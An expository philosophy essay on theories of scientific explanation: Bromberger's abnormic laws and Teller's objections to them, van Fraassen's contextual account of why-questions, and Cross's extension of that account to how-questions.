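A *general rule* is a lawlike generalisation, true or false, of the form

∀x(Fx → Gx)

where F and G may be conjunctions of several predicates. "No gas expands" is a general rule, and it is false. We can turn it into a truth by listing the exceptions. No sample of gas expands unless one of these conditions holds:

- **A₁.** Its temperature stays constant and its pressure falls.
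- **A₂.** Its pressure stays constant and its temperature rises.
- **A₃.** Its absolute temperature rises by a larger factor than its pressure.
- **A₄.** Its pressure falls by a larger factor than its absolute temperature.

The volume of a fixed amount of gas is roughly proportional to its absolute temperature divided by its pressure, so the gas expands under each condition. Read strictly, the list omits a gas whose temperature rises while its pressure falls, but a fifth condition would cover that case.

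Bromberger calls the resulting statement a *special abnormic law*. Such a law is true and lawlike, and it has the form

∀x(Fx → (Ex ↔ (A₁x ∨ … ∨ Aₙx)))

In the example, F is "is a sample of gas" and E is "expands". The double arrow means that a gas expands if one of the conditions holds and does not expand otherwise. In ordinary English, "unless" might express only the second half, that the gas does not expand otherwise, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Questions* point out that Bromberger clearly intends both. He imposes five further conditions to keep out trivial laws and redundant clauses.

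E and its negation, here "expands" and "does not expand", are the law's *antonymic predicates*. An abnormic law *completes* a general rule if the rule is false and dropping everything from "unless" onwards in the law leaves that rule. So the law about gases completes "No gas expands". Another of Bromberger's examples completes the rule that the velocity of an object does not change. It adds "unless the net force on it is not equal to zero".

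Some rules have exceptions of more than one kind, and a *general abnormic law* states which condition leads to which outcome. For example, when an object floating in a cylinder of liquid melts at room temperature, the level of the liquid rises unless the melted substance is at least as dense as the liquid. If the densities are equal, the level stays the same, and if the melted substance is denser, the level falls. With F for the starting conditions, the law is

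∀x(Fx → ((Rises x ↔ ¬(Equal x ∨ Denser x)) ∧ (Stays x ↔ Equal x) ∧ (Falls x ↔ Denser x)))

This law has three antonymic predicates, "rises", "stays the same" and "falls". It lets us explain why the water level in a glass stays the same when an ice cube melts. The melted ice has the same density as the water.

### The four clauses

Bromberger's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the 1966 version, has four clauses. A statement Q is the correct answer to "Why is it the case that P?" if and only if:

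1. There is an abnormic law L, and P applies one of L's antonymic predicates to some individual.
2. Q, together with L and some remaining premises, forms a D-N explanation of P.
3. The remaining premises, together with the general rule that L completes, would form a D-N explanation of a contrary of P if the rule and the contrary were not false. (Two statements are contraries if they cannot both be true.)
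4. If we remove a conjunct from the antecedent of that general rule, no abnormic law completes the result.

Let a be our sample of gas, and let P be "a expanded". Clause 1 holds because "expands" is an antonymic predicate of the law about gases. For clause 2, let Q be "The temperature of a rose at constant pressure", which is condition A₂. The only remaining premise is that a is a gas, and the deduction runs as follows:

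Ga, A₂a, ∀x(Gx → (Ex ↔ (A₁x ∨ A₂x ∨ A₃x ∨ A₄x))) ⊢ Ea

For clause 3, we take Q out of the premises and put the false general rule in place of the law:

Ga, ∀x(Gx → ¬Ex) ⊢ ¬Ea

The second deduction is valid, but it has a false premise and a false conclusion. Someone who trusted the rule and knew only that a was a gas would have expected it not to expand. The correct answer is the extra fact that, together with the true law, leads to the opposite conclusion.

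"It is a gas" is not the answer because it fails clause 3. If Q were Ga, the remaining premise would be A₂a. The rule "No gas expands" applies only to gases, so nothing follows from it and A₂a about whether a expanded. Clause 3 also fails if Q is "It is a gas, and its temperature rose at constant pressure", since no premise is then left to combine with the rule.

However, under a different law, the answer might include "It is a gas" after all. Suppose we complete the rule "Nothing expands" with "unless it is a gas whose temperature rises at constant pressure, or …". Being a gas would then be one of the special circumstances. If some abnormic law does complete "Nothing expands", then "No gas expands" fails clause 4, and the correct answer must mention that a is a gas. Otherwise, the shorter answer stands.

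The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that there is probably no such law. "Nothing expands unless it is a gas and …" is false however we finish it, because things other than gases expand too. A law that completes the rule would have to list every type of thing that can expand, with the conditions for each. The encyclopedia concedes that someone could dispute this. I would worry more that the correct answer to a question about a gas depends on whether one list can also cover copper, rubber and bread dough, which seems odd.

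The definition also covers questions that nobody would ask out of surprise, such as "Why did this gas *not* expand?", asked about a sample that someone left alone. We can't use the rule "No gas expands", because it predicts what happened and clause 3 requires a rule that predicts a contrary. But we can rewrite the law as "Every gas expands unless none of the four conditions holds", which completes the false rule "Every gas expands". The correct answer is then that none of the four conditions held. Nobody believes that every gas expands, so a general rule does not have to describe anyone's expectations.

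The four clauses are less good at picking out a single answer. "Its temperature rose at constant pressure, and Paris is in France" satisfies all four unless we also bar unneeded information from D-N explanations. Requiring the weakest premise that works would not help, because it would favour "One of the four conditions held". It would be better to require that Q state that the individual meets one of the conditions listed after "unless". Even then, a question can have several correct answers, because more than one abnormic law may complete the same rule.

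Bromberger defines only *correct* answers, which are always true. He does not say what would make a reply a false direct answer. Even if his definition covered human acts, it would not determine whether "She called because the Nile floods in summer" is a false answer or no answer at all. This omission fits his view of science, in which a why-question has a correct answer if the right law exists, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Someone who can think of no acceptable answer is in what he calls a p-predicament.

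### The plural of *cheval*

Bromberger also applies the theory to French grammar. The general rule is that all French nouns form their plural by adding *s*. The abnormic law that completes it lists the exceptions by their endings. Nouns in *-al*, apart from a few such as *bal* and *carnaval*, change the ending to *-aux*. Others add *x*, and nouns that already end in *s*, *x* or *z* add nothing. (The list, as later writers quote it, gets the nouns in *-ou* backwards: most of them add *s*, while *chou* and *genou* are among the few that add *x*. An abnormic law must be true, so the list needs correcting, but the correction does not affect *cheval*.)

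The correct answer to "Why is the plural of *cheval* *chevaux*?" is that *cheval* ends in *-al*. Together with the law and the premise that *cheval* is a French noun, this entails that the plural is *chevaux*. Without that answer, the general rule and the remaining premise entail that the plural is *chevals*. That conclusion is a contrary of the topic but not its negation, since the conclusion and the topic would both be false if the plural were *chevalx*. This is why clause 3 mentions contraries.

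Clause 4 is harder to check. The antecedent of the rule has two conjuncts, "French" and "noun". If we remove "French", we need a law about plurals in every language, which seems unattainable. If we remove "noun", we need a law about the plurals of all French words, and a good grammar of French comes close to providing one. If such a law exists, the correct answer becomes "because it is a noun that ends in *-al*". This is not a serious problem, but it shows again how much the answer depends on which other laws there are.

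The example is useful because the ending of a noun does not cause its plural the way heating causes a gas to expand. Bromberger's definition does not mention causes, so it treats the two cases alike.

### The pole and the wire again

For the 50-foot wire to explain why the pole is 40 feet high, we would need an abnormic law such as this:

> No straight, upright pole is 40 feet high unless a taut 50-foot wire runs from its top to a point 30 feet from its foot.

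Bromberger replies that this is not an abnormic law because it is false. Many 40-foot poles have no wire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that putting more conditions after "unless" would not make it one. This is presumably because attaching a wire does not change a pole's height. A list of conditions long enough to cover the poles without wires would therefore cover this pole too, making the wire condition redundant.

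But we can also bring the wire back by restricting the rule to poles that have one:

> No straight, upright pole with a taut 50-foot wire from its top to level ground is 40 feet high unless the wire meets the ground 30 feet from its foot.

This is true, by Pythagoras's theorem. If it is also lawlike, then "because the wire meets the ground 30 feet from its foot" satisfies clauses 1 to 3, and only clause 4 can exclude it. Without the condition about the wire, the rule becomes "No straight, upright pole is 40 feet high". Clause 4 excludes the answer only if some abnormic law completes this broader rule, so Bromberger needs such a law to exist. A list of every way a pole can come to be 40 feet high would do, but it is far from obvious that a finite list could cover them all.

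### Teller's counterexamples

Paul Teller found a law that completes the broader rule, though not one that helps Bromberger. In *On why-questions* (1974), he considers what *would* happen if someone attached a wire:

> No straight, upright pole is 40 feet high unless a taut 50-foot wire from its top would touch the ground 30 feet from its foot.

A 40-foot pole has this property even if nobody ever attaches a wire to it, so the absence of wires no longer makes the law false. By Bromberger's definition, the pole is 40 feet high *because* a 50-foot wire would touch the ground 30 feet away. Teller finds this answer as objectionable as the original one, and he seems to be right, since the pole's height explains why the wire would touch the ground there.

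Bromberger faces a dilemma. If Teller's statement is an abnormic law, the answer about the imaginary wire is correct. If it isn't, and no other law completes the rule about poles, clause 4 does not exclude the answer about where the actual wire meets the ground.

Bromberger could exclude both answers by denying, as a defender of Hempel might, that theorems of geometry are laws of nature. But then he would not need abnormic laws to deal with the wire example, and Teller has a method for producing counterexamples that do not rely on geometry.

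The method takes a counterexample to Hempel's model and turns it into one to Bromberger's. It relies on the fact that we can rewrite an abnormic law in certain logically equivalent ways and still have an abnormic law. AcaWiki's *On Why Questions*, a short summary of Teller's paper, gives the example "No rubber is brittle unless it is cold". In symbols, with R for rubber, B for brittle and C for cold, this is

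∀x(Rx → (Bx ↔ Cx))

The double arrow is symmetric, so we can swap B and C to get "No rubber is cold unless it is brittle". If "because it is cold" correctly answers "Why is this piece of rubber brittle?", then "because it is brittle" seems to correctly answer "Why is this piece of rubber cold?"

Bromberger has a reasonable reply in this case. If we remove "rubber" from the rule "No rubber is cold", we get "Nothing is cold", which we can arguably use physics to complete with "unless its molecules are moving slowly". The rule about rubber then fails clause 4, so brittleness does not explain the cold. But the reply works only if there is no equally general law about brittleness. Otherwise "No rubber is brittle" also fails clause 4, and we lose the good answer, that the rubber is brittle because it is cold.

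### The 1992 revision

Bromberger reprinted the paper in his book *On What We Know We Don't Know* (1992) and changed clause 4. In the old clause, we remove a conjunct from the antecedent of the general rule. In the new one, we replace the antecedent with any weaker expression, meaning one that the antecedent entails but that does not entail the antecedent. If an abnormic law completes any of the resulting rules, the original rule fails.

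Under the 1992 clause, whether a rule passes no longer depends on how many words we use to write it. Suppose we introduce the word "wole" for a straight, upright pole with a taut 50-foot wire from its top to level ground. We can then write the restricted rule as "No wole is 40 feet high". This antecedent has only one conjunct, so under the 1966 clause we can't drop the condition about the wire and keep the one about the pole. Under the 1992 clause we can replace "wole" with "straight, upright pole", because every wole is one by definition.

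Shaheen says that Bromberger revised the account to exclude Teller's counterexamples, but the new clause does not seem to exclude the imaginary wire. Teller's rule about poles does fail the clause, because we can weaken "straight, upright pole" to "object standing on level ground". The test with the wire also works for towers and trees if we measure from the point directly below the top. But the law that makes Teller's rule fail is a more general version of the same rule, and it gives the same answer to the question about the pole. Weakening the antecedent further leads to still more general versions.

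Reversed answers are also a problem, as we can see from Bromberger's own law about velocity. By that law, an object changes velocity if and only if a net force acts on it. Swapping the two sides gives an equivalent statement:

> The net force on an object is zero unless its velocity changes.

The law that the net force on an object is zero unless its velocity changes completes the false rule that the net force on every object is zero. Suppose a ball speeds up as it rolls down a slope. If "because there was a net force on it" is the correct answer to "Why did its velocity change?", then "because its velocity changed" is the correct answer to "Why was there a net force on it?" Neither version of clause 4 can distinguish the two answers, because this law and its converse already apply to all objects and so cannot be extended to a wider class. Hempel's pendulum raises the same difficulty.

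The new clause may also be too strict. "Is a gas" entails "is a gas or a piece of copper", but not the other way round, so we have to ask whether an abnormic law completes "Nothing that is a gas or a piece of copper expands". If there is a list of conditions for gases and another for copper, we can combine them into "unless it is a gas and A₁ holds, or …, or it is copper and …". The combined statement is true if the separate laws are. "No gas expands" then fails the new clause, and "its temperature rose at constant pressure" is no longer the correct answer to Bromberger's own question. Under the 1966 clause, this result would have required a law about everything that expands, but under the new one a law about one other substance is enough.

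Bromberger could reply that a generalisation about things that are "a gas or a piece of copper" is not lawlike. That is plausible, but he has no definition of lawlikeness to support it, and Hempel and Oppenheim had already failed to exclude artificial predicates such as "ferple" by purely formal means. According to AcaWiki, Teller similarly objected that Hempel's and Bromberger's accounts are not purely formal, because both depend on the problematic notion of a lawlike statement.

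Teller offered no replacement theory, but he suggested that it might help to describe the contexts in which people look for explanations. In the case of the ball on the slope, the logical form of the law does not distinguish the good answer from the reversed one, so one would look for the difference in what people want to know when they ask about forces.

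## Van Fraassen: explanation as an answer in a context

Bas van Fraassen took up an idea Teller had left undeveloped, that a theory of explanation should describe the contexts in which people ask for one. In chapter 5 of *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question and that the words of a why-question rarely settle what someone is asking. The context must supply the alternatives the asker has in mind and the sort of reason they want.

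### Why an empiricist wants such a theory

Van Fraassen's main aim in the book is to defend *constructive empiricism*, the view that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate if what it implies about observable things is true. Someone who accepts atomic theory need only believe that it gets the observable phenomena right, and can stay agnostic about atoms. Scientific realists hold that science aims at theories that are true about unobservable things as well.

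Realists can argue that science aims at truth because it aims to explain, and nothing explains unless it is true. The second premise comes from Hempel and Oppenheim's condition R4, which van Fraassen rejects. We say that Newton's theory explained the tides and Bohr's theory of the atom explained the spectrum of hydrogen, although we know that both theories are false. A defender of R4 could say that Newton's explanation was approximately right. This is harder to say of Bohr's, because later physicists gave up the exact electron orbits it relied on.

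Realists also argue that a theory's explanatory success is a reason to believe it, beyond its fit with observation. This argument would have some force if explanation were a special relation between theory and world, beyond accurate description. Van Fraassen therefore treats explanation as a *use* of information. To explain a rise in oil prices, we give facts about supply, producers and consumption that we would also give to someone who wanted the oil market described. They count as an explanation because they answer a particular question. So explanation is a relation between a theory, a fact and a context, and a theory's explanatory power is a *pragmatic* virtue, which depends partly on the people who use the theory.

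He adds that scientists do not always insist on explanation. Newton published his theory of gravitation while admitting that he could not give the cause of gravity, but he could hardly have published a theory that he knew to conflict with observation. On this view, the search for explanations is still worthwhile because it is also a search for stronger and better unified theories.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* describes the doctrine as highly influential but not widely held. A realist can still accept van Fraassen's account of why-questions, because its definitions do not distinguish between observable and unobservable things.

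### The three parts of a why-question

"Why did Adam eat the apple?" can express several questions, depending on which word the speaker stresses. The speaker may want to know why it was Adam who ate it, why he ate the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the third question but a bad answer to the second. All three questions have the same normal form in Bromberger's account. Van Fraassen credits the point to Bengt Hansson, who circulated it in unpublished work in 1974.

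Van Fraassen accordingly identifies a why-question with a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩.

- **P** is the topic.
- **X** is the contrast class, a set of propositions that includes P. Its other members are the foils.
- **R** is the relevance relation. A proposition A must bear R to the pair ⟨P, X⟩ to be the sort of reason the asker wants.

Suppose a short circuit in a power station has left a conductor warped, and an engineer asks why it is warped. The foil may be that another conductor warped, or that this one kept its shape. The engineer may want the events that led up to the warping, such as someone closing a switch. If everyone knows those events, the engineer may want the standing conditions that allowed them to warp the conductor, such as a magnetic field of a certain strength. The engineer may even ask, perhaps mistakenly, what function the warped shape serves. These three requests each have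 a different R.

Shaheen (2010), in *Relevance-Based Partition Semantics for Why-Questions*, suggests a useful way to find the contrast class X, which is to take a simpler question that P answers and collect its possible answers. If P is "The shadow is 10 feet long", X may contain the answers to "How long is the shadow?" or the answers to "What is 10 feet long?" This makes X much like one of Hamblin's sets of possible answers. Philosophers dispute whether every why-question needs a contrast class. Temple (1988), in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, argues that the contrastive and plain readings should be equivalent.

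### What "because" contributes

An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", and van Fraassen calls A its *core*. Where P₁, P₂ and so on are the foils, a direct answer to ⟨P, X, R⟩ is any proposition that is true exactly when

P ∧ ¬P₁ ∧ ¬P₂ ∧ … ∧ A

is true, provided that A bears R to ⟨P, X⟩. The answer is true if the topic is true, the foils are false and the core is true. As far as truth is concerned, "because" could be replaced by "and".

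In an answer of the form "because A", the word "because" signals that A is the sort of reason the asker requested. Van Fraassen imagines someone asking why he got up at seven. If they want to know what led up to it, he can say "because the milkman's clatter woke me". If they want his motive, he would say that he had no real reason and got up from habit after the clatter woke him. He mentions the clatter both times, but he says "because" only when it is the sort of reason the asker wanted.

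This definition keeps causes and necessities out of what an answer asserts, which suits an empiricist. Many philosophers would object that "because" means more, perhaps that P would not have happened without A. Van Fraassen replies that such conditionals depend on what the speaker holds fixed. Suppose a fuse leads to a barrel of gunpowder. Someone thinking about the gunpowder says that if Tom lit the fuse, there would be an explosion. Someone who knows how cautious Tom is says there would not be, because Tom would disconnect the fuse first. Scientific theories do not determine which fact to hold fixed, so van Fraassen concludes that these conditionals are not part of the scientific description of the world. If we analysed "because" in terms of them, its meaning would again depend on context.

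The definition also settles a case that Bromberger's theory left open. If a friend asks why someone called, "because the Nile floods in summer" does not count as an answer, even a false one, because the flood does not bear the friend's relevance relation to the topic.

"Because her mother was ill" is more awkward for van Fraassen. Suppose her mother was ill, but she called about something else. If R covers any recent event in her family, the answer is direct and true, which seems wrong. Van Fraassen allows the context to set a stricter R, which here would have to pick out her motive for calling. That gives the right result, but R then supplies the connection that most people expect "because" to express.

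R also has to distinguish between propositions that are always true or false together. According to atomic physics, a material has the atomic structure of sodium if and only if it has sodium's characteristic spectrum. The structure can explain things that the spectrum cannot, including the spectrum itself. But if a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and we consider only worlds that the theory allows, the two propositions are identical and R cannot hold of only one. Van Fraassen is inclined to distinguish propositions more finely, for instance by the facts that make them true. This means giving up the simple account of propositions used in the partition and inquisitive models.

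### When a question arises and when it has an answer

From his definition of a direct answer, van Fraassen derives three presuppositions of a why-question.

1. The topic is true.
2. All the foils are false.
3. At least one proposition that bears R to the topic and contrast class is true.

He calls (1) and (2) together the *central presupposition*. The foils must be false, which limits what can go into X. If we ask why burning methane produced carbon dioxide rather than some other gas, "it produced water vapour" cannot be among the foils, because burning methane produces that too.

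In the general theory of questions, a question arises when all its presuppositions are true. Van Fraassen thinks why-questions need a different definition, because we judge them against the theories and facts we accept. Let K be the body of theory and information that the people in the conversation take for granted. A why-question *arises* in that context if and only if K implies the central presupposition and does not imply that any presupposition is false.

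A question does not arise if K does not imply that the topic is true and the foils false. We ask why Peter rather than Paul is ill only if we accept that Peter is ill and Paul is not. A question also does not arise if K implies that no relevant proposition is true, in which case we reject the request. If K implies the central presupposition and leaves (3) open, the question arises, whether or not it has an answer.

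By 1609 Kepler, for example, accepted that the planets move in ellipses and not in circles, and nothing he accepted ruled out there being a reason for this. The question of why they do so therefore arose for him, and it would have arisen even if there had been no reason.

### Paresis, twice

Paresis is a severe illness that strikes only people with latent, untreated syphilis. If a patient asks why he has it, a doctor will say that he had syphilis and nobody treated it. That seems to be a good explanation, yet it gives no grounds to expect paresis, since only a small proportion of people with untreated syphilis get it. The case counts against Hempel's view that an adequate answer must also be a potential reason to believe the topic. But the doctor's answer does not explain why this patient fell ill and others with syphilis did not. Van Fraassen thinks we waver because the words "Why does he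 have paresis?" express more than one question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through two versions. In both, the topic is that John has paresis, and R picks out causal factors that led John to get it while the others did not.

Suppose first that ten people, including John, have untreated syphilis, and only John develops paresis. Each foil is the proposition that a particular one of the other nine develops it. "John had untreated syphilis" is true, but the same is true of the other nine, so it cannot distinguish him from them. If paresis develops purely by chance in people with untreated syphilis, no proposition bears R to this topic and contrast class, so presupposition (3) is false and the question has no true answer.

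Whether the question arises depends on what people accept. Doctors who think some undiscovered factor may be at work accept nothing that contradicts (3), so the question arises for them. If they became convinced that only chance is involved, the question would no longer arise, and they would be right to reject it. Van Fraassen compares the case with a uranium atom that decays at one moment and not another. Medical researchers hope to find out more about paresis, but physicists who regard atomic theory as complete do not expect to find a reason for the timing.

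If the foils are now that Bill has paresis and that Sarah has paresis, and neither of them ever had syphilis, the question has an answer. John has paresis, and Bill and Sarah do not, because John had syphilis and they did not. The foils have changed, but the topic, the illness and the kind of reason requested are the same.

This treatment of the ten patients assumes a fairly strict R. If R covered anything in John's medical history, "John had untreated syphilis" would be relevant and true, so the question would have a true direct answer, though a useless one. Van Fraassen allows for this when he says that a question whose presuppositions are all true may still have no *telling* answer, and he offers three tests of how good an answer is.

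### Three tests of an answer

If K implies that A, the core of the answer, is false, we rule the answer out. Otherwise we ask how probable K makes A.

To assess how far the core A favours the topic over the foils, van Fraassen uses only a part of K, called K(Q), that does not imply the topic. He cannot use all of K, because K contains the topic and so makes the topic certain whatever A is. He leaves it to the context to determine K(Q), and admits that neither he nor his rivals can say much about how it does so.

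An answer A gets the highest marks if A and K(Q) together imply that the topic is true and the foils are false. A D-N explanation whose law belongs to K(Q) can therefore be an ideal case of favouring. This also suggests why we explain a gas's expansion by its temperature and pressure without adding that it is a gas, a result for which Bromberger needed abnormic laws. If K(Q) already contains the law and the fact that the sample is a gas, repeating either cannot change the odds.

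When nothing that conclusive is available, A should shift probability from the foils to the topic. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Proposition | Probability given K(Q) | Probability given K(Q) and "John had untreated syphilis; Bill and Sarah never had it" |
|---|---|---|
| John has paresis | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Bill has paresis | 0.002 | 0 |
| Sarah has paresis | 0.002 | 0 |

Before the answer, nothing distinguished John from Bill and Sarah. After it, John is the only one of the three who could have paresis, although the probability that he has it is only 0.05. If the foils are instead the nine others with syphilis, and K(Q) already contains the fact that all ten have it, each of the ten has a 0.05 probability of paresis both before and after the answer, so "John had untreated syphilis" does not favour John's having paresis over any of the others having it.

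An answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. In van Fraassen's example there are a thousand alternatives. At first the topic and nine foils each have a probability of 0.099, and the other 990 foils share the remaining 0.01. The answer lowers the topic's probability only to 0.09 but puts every foil at about 0.0009, so the topic is now about 99 times as probable as each of them.

Van Fraassen proposes no formula for favouring, but he says that the topic's minimum odds against the foils should rise and that the number of foils at those odds should fall. In his example the number of such foils rises from 9 to 999, so it presumably matters only when the minimum odds stay much the same.

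An answer must do more than change the topic's probability. In an example van Fraassen takes from Nancy Cartwright, a gardener sprays some poison ivy with a defoliant that kills nine plants in ten, and someone asks why a surviving plant is alive. The answer "Because it was sprayed" cites something that affects the plant's chance of survival, so it meets a standard of statistical relevance that Salmon once proposed, but the spray favours the foil, that the plant is dead.

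Overall probabilities can also fail to reflect favouring. Suppose, again with invented figures, that smoking raises the rate of heart disease from 10% to 30% among people who exercise and from 50% to 70% among people who do not. If three-quarters of smokers exercise and a quarter of non-smokers do, the overall rate is 40% in both groups. For such cases, van Fraassen adds the rule that A favours the topic if it does so within every relevant subgroup.

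**Do other answers make this one irrelevant?** We also compare the answer with its rivals, asking whether they are more probable, whether they favour the topic more, and whether they *screen it off*. A proposition C screens off A from P if, once we know C, learning A makes no difference to the probability of P:

Pr(P | C ∧ A) = Pr(P | C)

Suppose a university admits a smaller proportion of women than of men, but each department admits both at about the same rate. The overall difference arises because more women apply to departments that reject most applicants. If Janet applied to the history department and was rejected, "because she is a woman" appears to favour the topic, that she was not admitted. "Because she applied to history" is the better answer because it screens off the first. Given her choice of department, her sex makes little difference to her chance of admission.

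For this test, van Fraassen requires C itself to be the core of an answer to the same question, so a motive cannot displace an answer when the asker wanted a physical mechanism. A screened-off answer may also be incomplete rather than wrong. "He received a heavy blow on the head" is not a bad answer to "Why is Peter dead?" just because someone could state the exact force of the blow. Van Fraassen concludes only that if C screens off A and A does not screen off C, C is better in some respect.

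He has less confidence in these tests than in the rest of the theory and gives no way to combine them into a single score. Leaving them separate seems sensible, since a likely answer that favours the topic slightly and an unlikely one that favours it strongly are useful for different purposes.

### Rejected requests and the asker's interests

Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions test whether a proposed deduction explains its conclusion. When no deduction meets a request for explanation, the conditions don't determine whether science has yet to satisfy the request or is right to refuse it, though scientists treat these cases very differently. Followers of Aristotle asked why a body keeps its velocity when no force acts on it, and Galileo's followers rejected the question. Van Fraassen also notes that the same request can gain or lose its standing. Chemists before Lavoisier explained the qualities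 of compounds, nineteenth-century chemists did not think these needed explaining, and later chemists explained them again. His theory can describe such changes as changes in K, the accepted background knowledge.

Van Fraassen's account also builds the asker's interests into the question. He borrows the example of a fatal car crash from N. R. Hanson. A physician gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner as tall shrubs at the turning. They are answering different questions, so their answers are not rivals. The planner takes the state of the brakes as given and asks what else could have prevented the crash, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given.

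Van Fraassen denies that there is a complete explanation of the crash of which each of them sees only a part. A being who knew everything but had no particular interests would never ask why the crash happened. It would have all the information needed to answer anyone's question, but that information would not itself be an explanation.

Hempel could accept some of this, since he already let the context decide which sentence we want explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that traditional theories can also treat the choice of foils as part of specifying what needs explaining. The disagreement is over R, because van Fraassen thinks that the asker's interests also help to determine which facts count as reasons. He uses this to explain why the wire does not explain the height of the pole. Someone who asks about the height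 usually wants to know how the pole came to be that high, and a wire attached afterwards played no part in that. He adds a story about a tower and its shadow in which a different interest is meant to reverse the usual direction of explanation.

For van Fraassen, a factor must be relevant according to accepted science before context can make it relevant to an explanation. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon object that without limits on R, almost anything could explain almost anything. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that on van Fraassen's account accepted theories fix the range of scientifically relevant factors, and the asker's interests select from that range.

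That is the most defensible version of the theory, but it makes R depend heavily on what scientists already agree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists sometimes accept that a model is true and still dispute whether it explains a phenomenon. Van Fraassen's theory can represent the two sides as using different relevance relations, but it gives them no way to decide between those relations.

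## Cross: one theory for why-questions and how-questions

In his chapter "The Pragmatics of Explanation", van Fraassen (1980) equates explanations with answers to why-questions. Charles Cross accepts this approach, but in *Explanation and the Theory of Questions* (1991) he argues that some explanations answer how-questions, and he extends van Fraassen's theory to cover both kinds of question. He also argues that philosophers can take this approach without accepting constructive empiricism.

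### Which how-questions ask for an explanation

Cross's test for an explanation-seeking how-question is whether we can paraphrase "how" as "in what way". "How do DNA molecules replicate?" passes because it means the same as "In what way do DNA molecules replicate?" We can't paraphrase "How far is it to Cleveland?" this way, and its answer is a distance, which explains nothing.

Van Fraassen held that context determines whether someone asking why wants a cause, a motive or a function. How-questions ask about ways, which also come in several kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on questions, which Cross co-wrote, lists seven.

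| Kind of way | What someone might ask |
|---|---|
| Process | How do DNA molecules replicate? |
| Method | How does a surgeon remove an appendix? |
| Means | How did you get that money? |
| Manner | How did you behave at the party? |
| Road | How did you get here? |
| Argument | How will you justify this? |
| Respect | How do these differ? |

The DNA question supports Cross's point well. The answer, that the molecule's two strands separate and each serves as a template for a new partner, is plainly an explanation, and it tells us how DNA replicates, not why. Some of the other cases are less convincing. "Badly" may be a true answer to the question about the party, and "in colour" to the question about how two things differ, but neither seems to explain anything. So the test picks out questions about ways, some of which call only for a description. But Cross's case against van Fraassen needs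 only one how-question whose answer is an explanation.

### True foils and false foils

Cross gives how-questions the form "How is P, in contrast to the rest of X, the case?" An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, in this way: A". X is again a contrast class that contains the topic and its foils, and A is the core of the answer. Two of his examples differ in an important way:

- How do DNA molecules, in contrast to molecules of benzene and hexane, replicate?
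- How do reptiles, in contrast to mammals and birds, reproduce?

Benzene and hexane molecules do not replicate, so the foils of the DNA question are false. The asker wants to know what feature enables DNA to replicate and is missing from the other two. DNA's paired strands are a good answer because benzene and hexane have nothing like them.

Mammals and birds do reproduce, so the foils of the reptile question are true. The asker wants to know how reptiles reproduce differently from mammals and birds. "By internal fertilisation" would be a poor answer, because all three groups do that. A better answer is that most reptiles lay eggs and leave them to hatch, whereas most birds sit on theirs and nearly all mammals bear live young.

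Van Fraassen's triple ⟨P, X, R⟩ cannot represent the reptile question, because he requires all the foils to be false. On his account the question would presuppose that mammals and birds do not reproduce, and we would have to correct the asker instead of answering, even though the asker has made no mistake.

### The contrast value

Cross therefore identifies an explanatory question with a quadruple, ⟨P, X, R, n⟩. The new component n, the *contrast value*, is either 0 or 1. If n = 0, the question presupposes that the topic is the only true member of X. If n = 1, it presupposes that every member of X is true.

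Let P₁, P₂ and so on be the foils. A proposition B is a direct answer to ⟨P, X, R, n⟩ if and only if there is some A that bears R to ⟨P, X, n⟩ and B is true exactly when the following holds:

- for n = 0: A ∧ P ∧ ¬P₁ ∧ ¬P₂ ∧ …
- for n = 1: A ∧ P ∧ P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ …

A direct answer to the DNA question is true if DNA replicates, benzene and hexane do not, and the core about the strands is true. A direct answer to the reptile question is true if reptiles, mammals and birds all reproduce and the core is true.

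We get van Fraassen's why-questions from this definition by setting n = 0 and letting R hold only of reasons. The formula is then his truth condition for a direct answer, so the question has the same three presuppositions as on his account. Changing n to 1 changes only the presupposition about the foils. "Birds don't reproduce" would then be a corrective answer to the reptile question, just as "benzene replicates too" is to the DNA question.

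The two formulas agree when X contains only the topic. There are then no foils, so both formulas reduce to A ∧ P and n makes no difference. Cross can use this case to represent "How do reptiles reproduce?" when the asker has no comparison in mind.

Van Fraassen's test of how far an answer favours the topic over the foils does not carry over to n = 1. Someone who asks the reptile question already accepts that all three groups reproduce, so making it less likely that birds do would not improve an answer. We should instead ask how well the answer distinguishes the reptiles' way of reproducing from the others. The truth conditions do not require an answer to do this, since "by internal fertilisation" satisfies the formula for n = 1. Only R can exclude that answer, and Cross, like van Fraassen, puts no general limits on R.

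### The therapy group

Cross argues that why-questions, like how-questions, can have true foils, so true foils don't mark a difference in structure between the two. Suppose a therapist asks each member of a group of alcoholics why they, in contrast to the others, started drinking too much. For Maria, the topic is that Maria started drinking too much, and the foils are that Ben did, that Chloe did, and so on, all of which are true. The therapist wants to know what distinguishes Maria's alcoholism from the others'. Perhaps she began after a death in the family, while Ben began at business dinners.

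Cross concludes from this and other evidence that why-questions and how-questions are a single kind of question, with the structure ⟨P, X, R, n⟩, and that they differ in R. We ask with "why" and answer with "because" when A has to be a reason, and we ask with "how" and answer with "by" or "in this way" when A has to be a way. The same fact can often answer both questions, which supports this view. For example, "Someone left the window open" answers both "Why did the room get cold?" and "How did the room get cold?"

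The philosopher Mark Risjord resists the argument in *Woodcutters and Witchcraft* (2000). He proposes that the therapist's question has contrast value 0 but refers to the topics of other value-0 why-questions that someone has raised or could raise in the same conversation. Maria's question might then have the false foil that she went on drinking moderately. The phrase "in contrast to the others" would refer to the questions the therapist puts to Ben and Chloe, rather than list foils.

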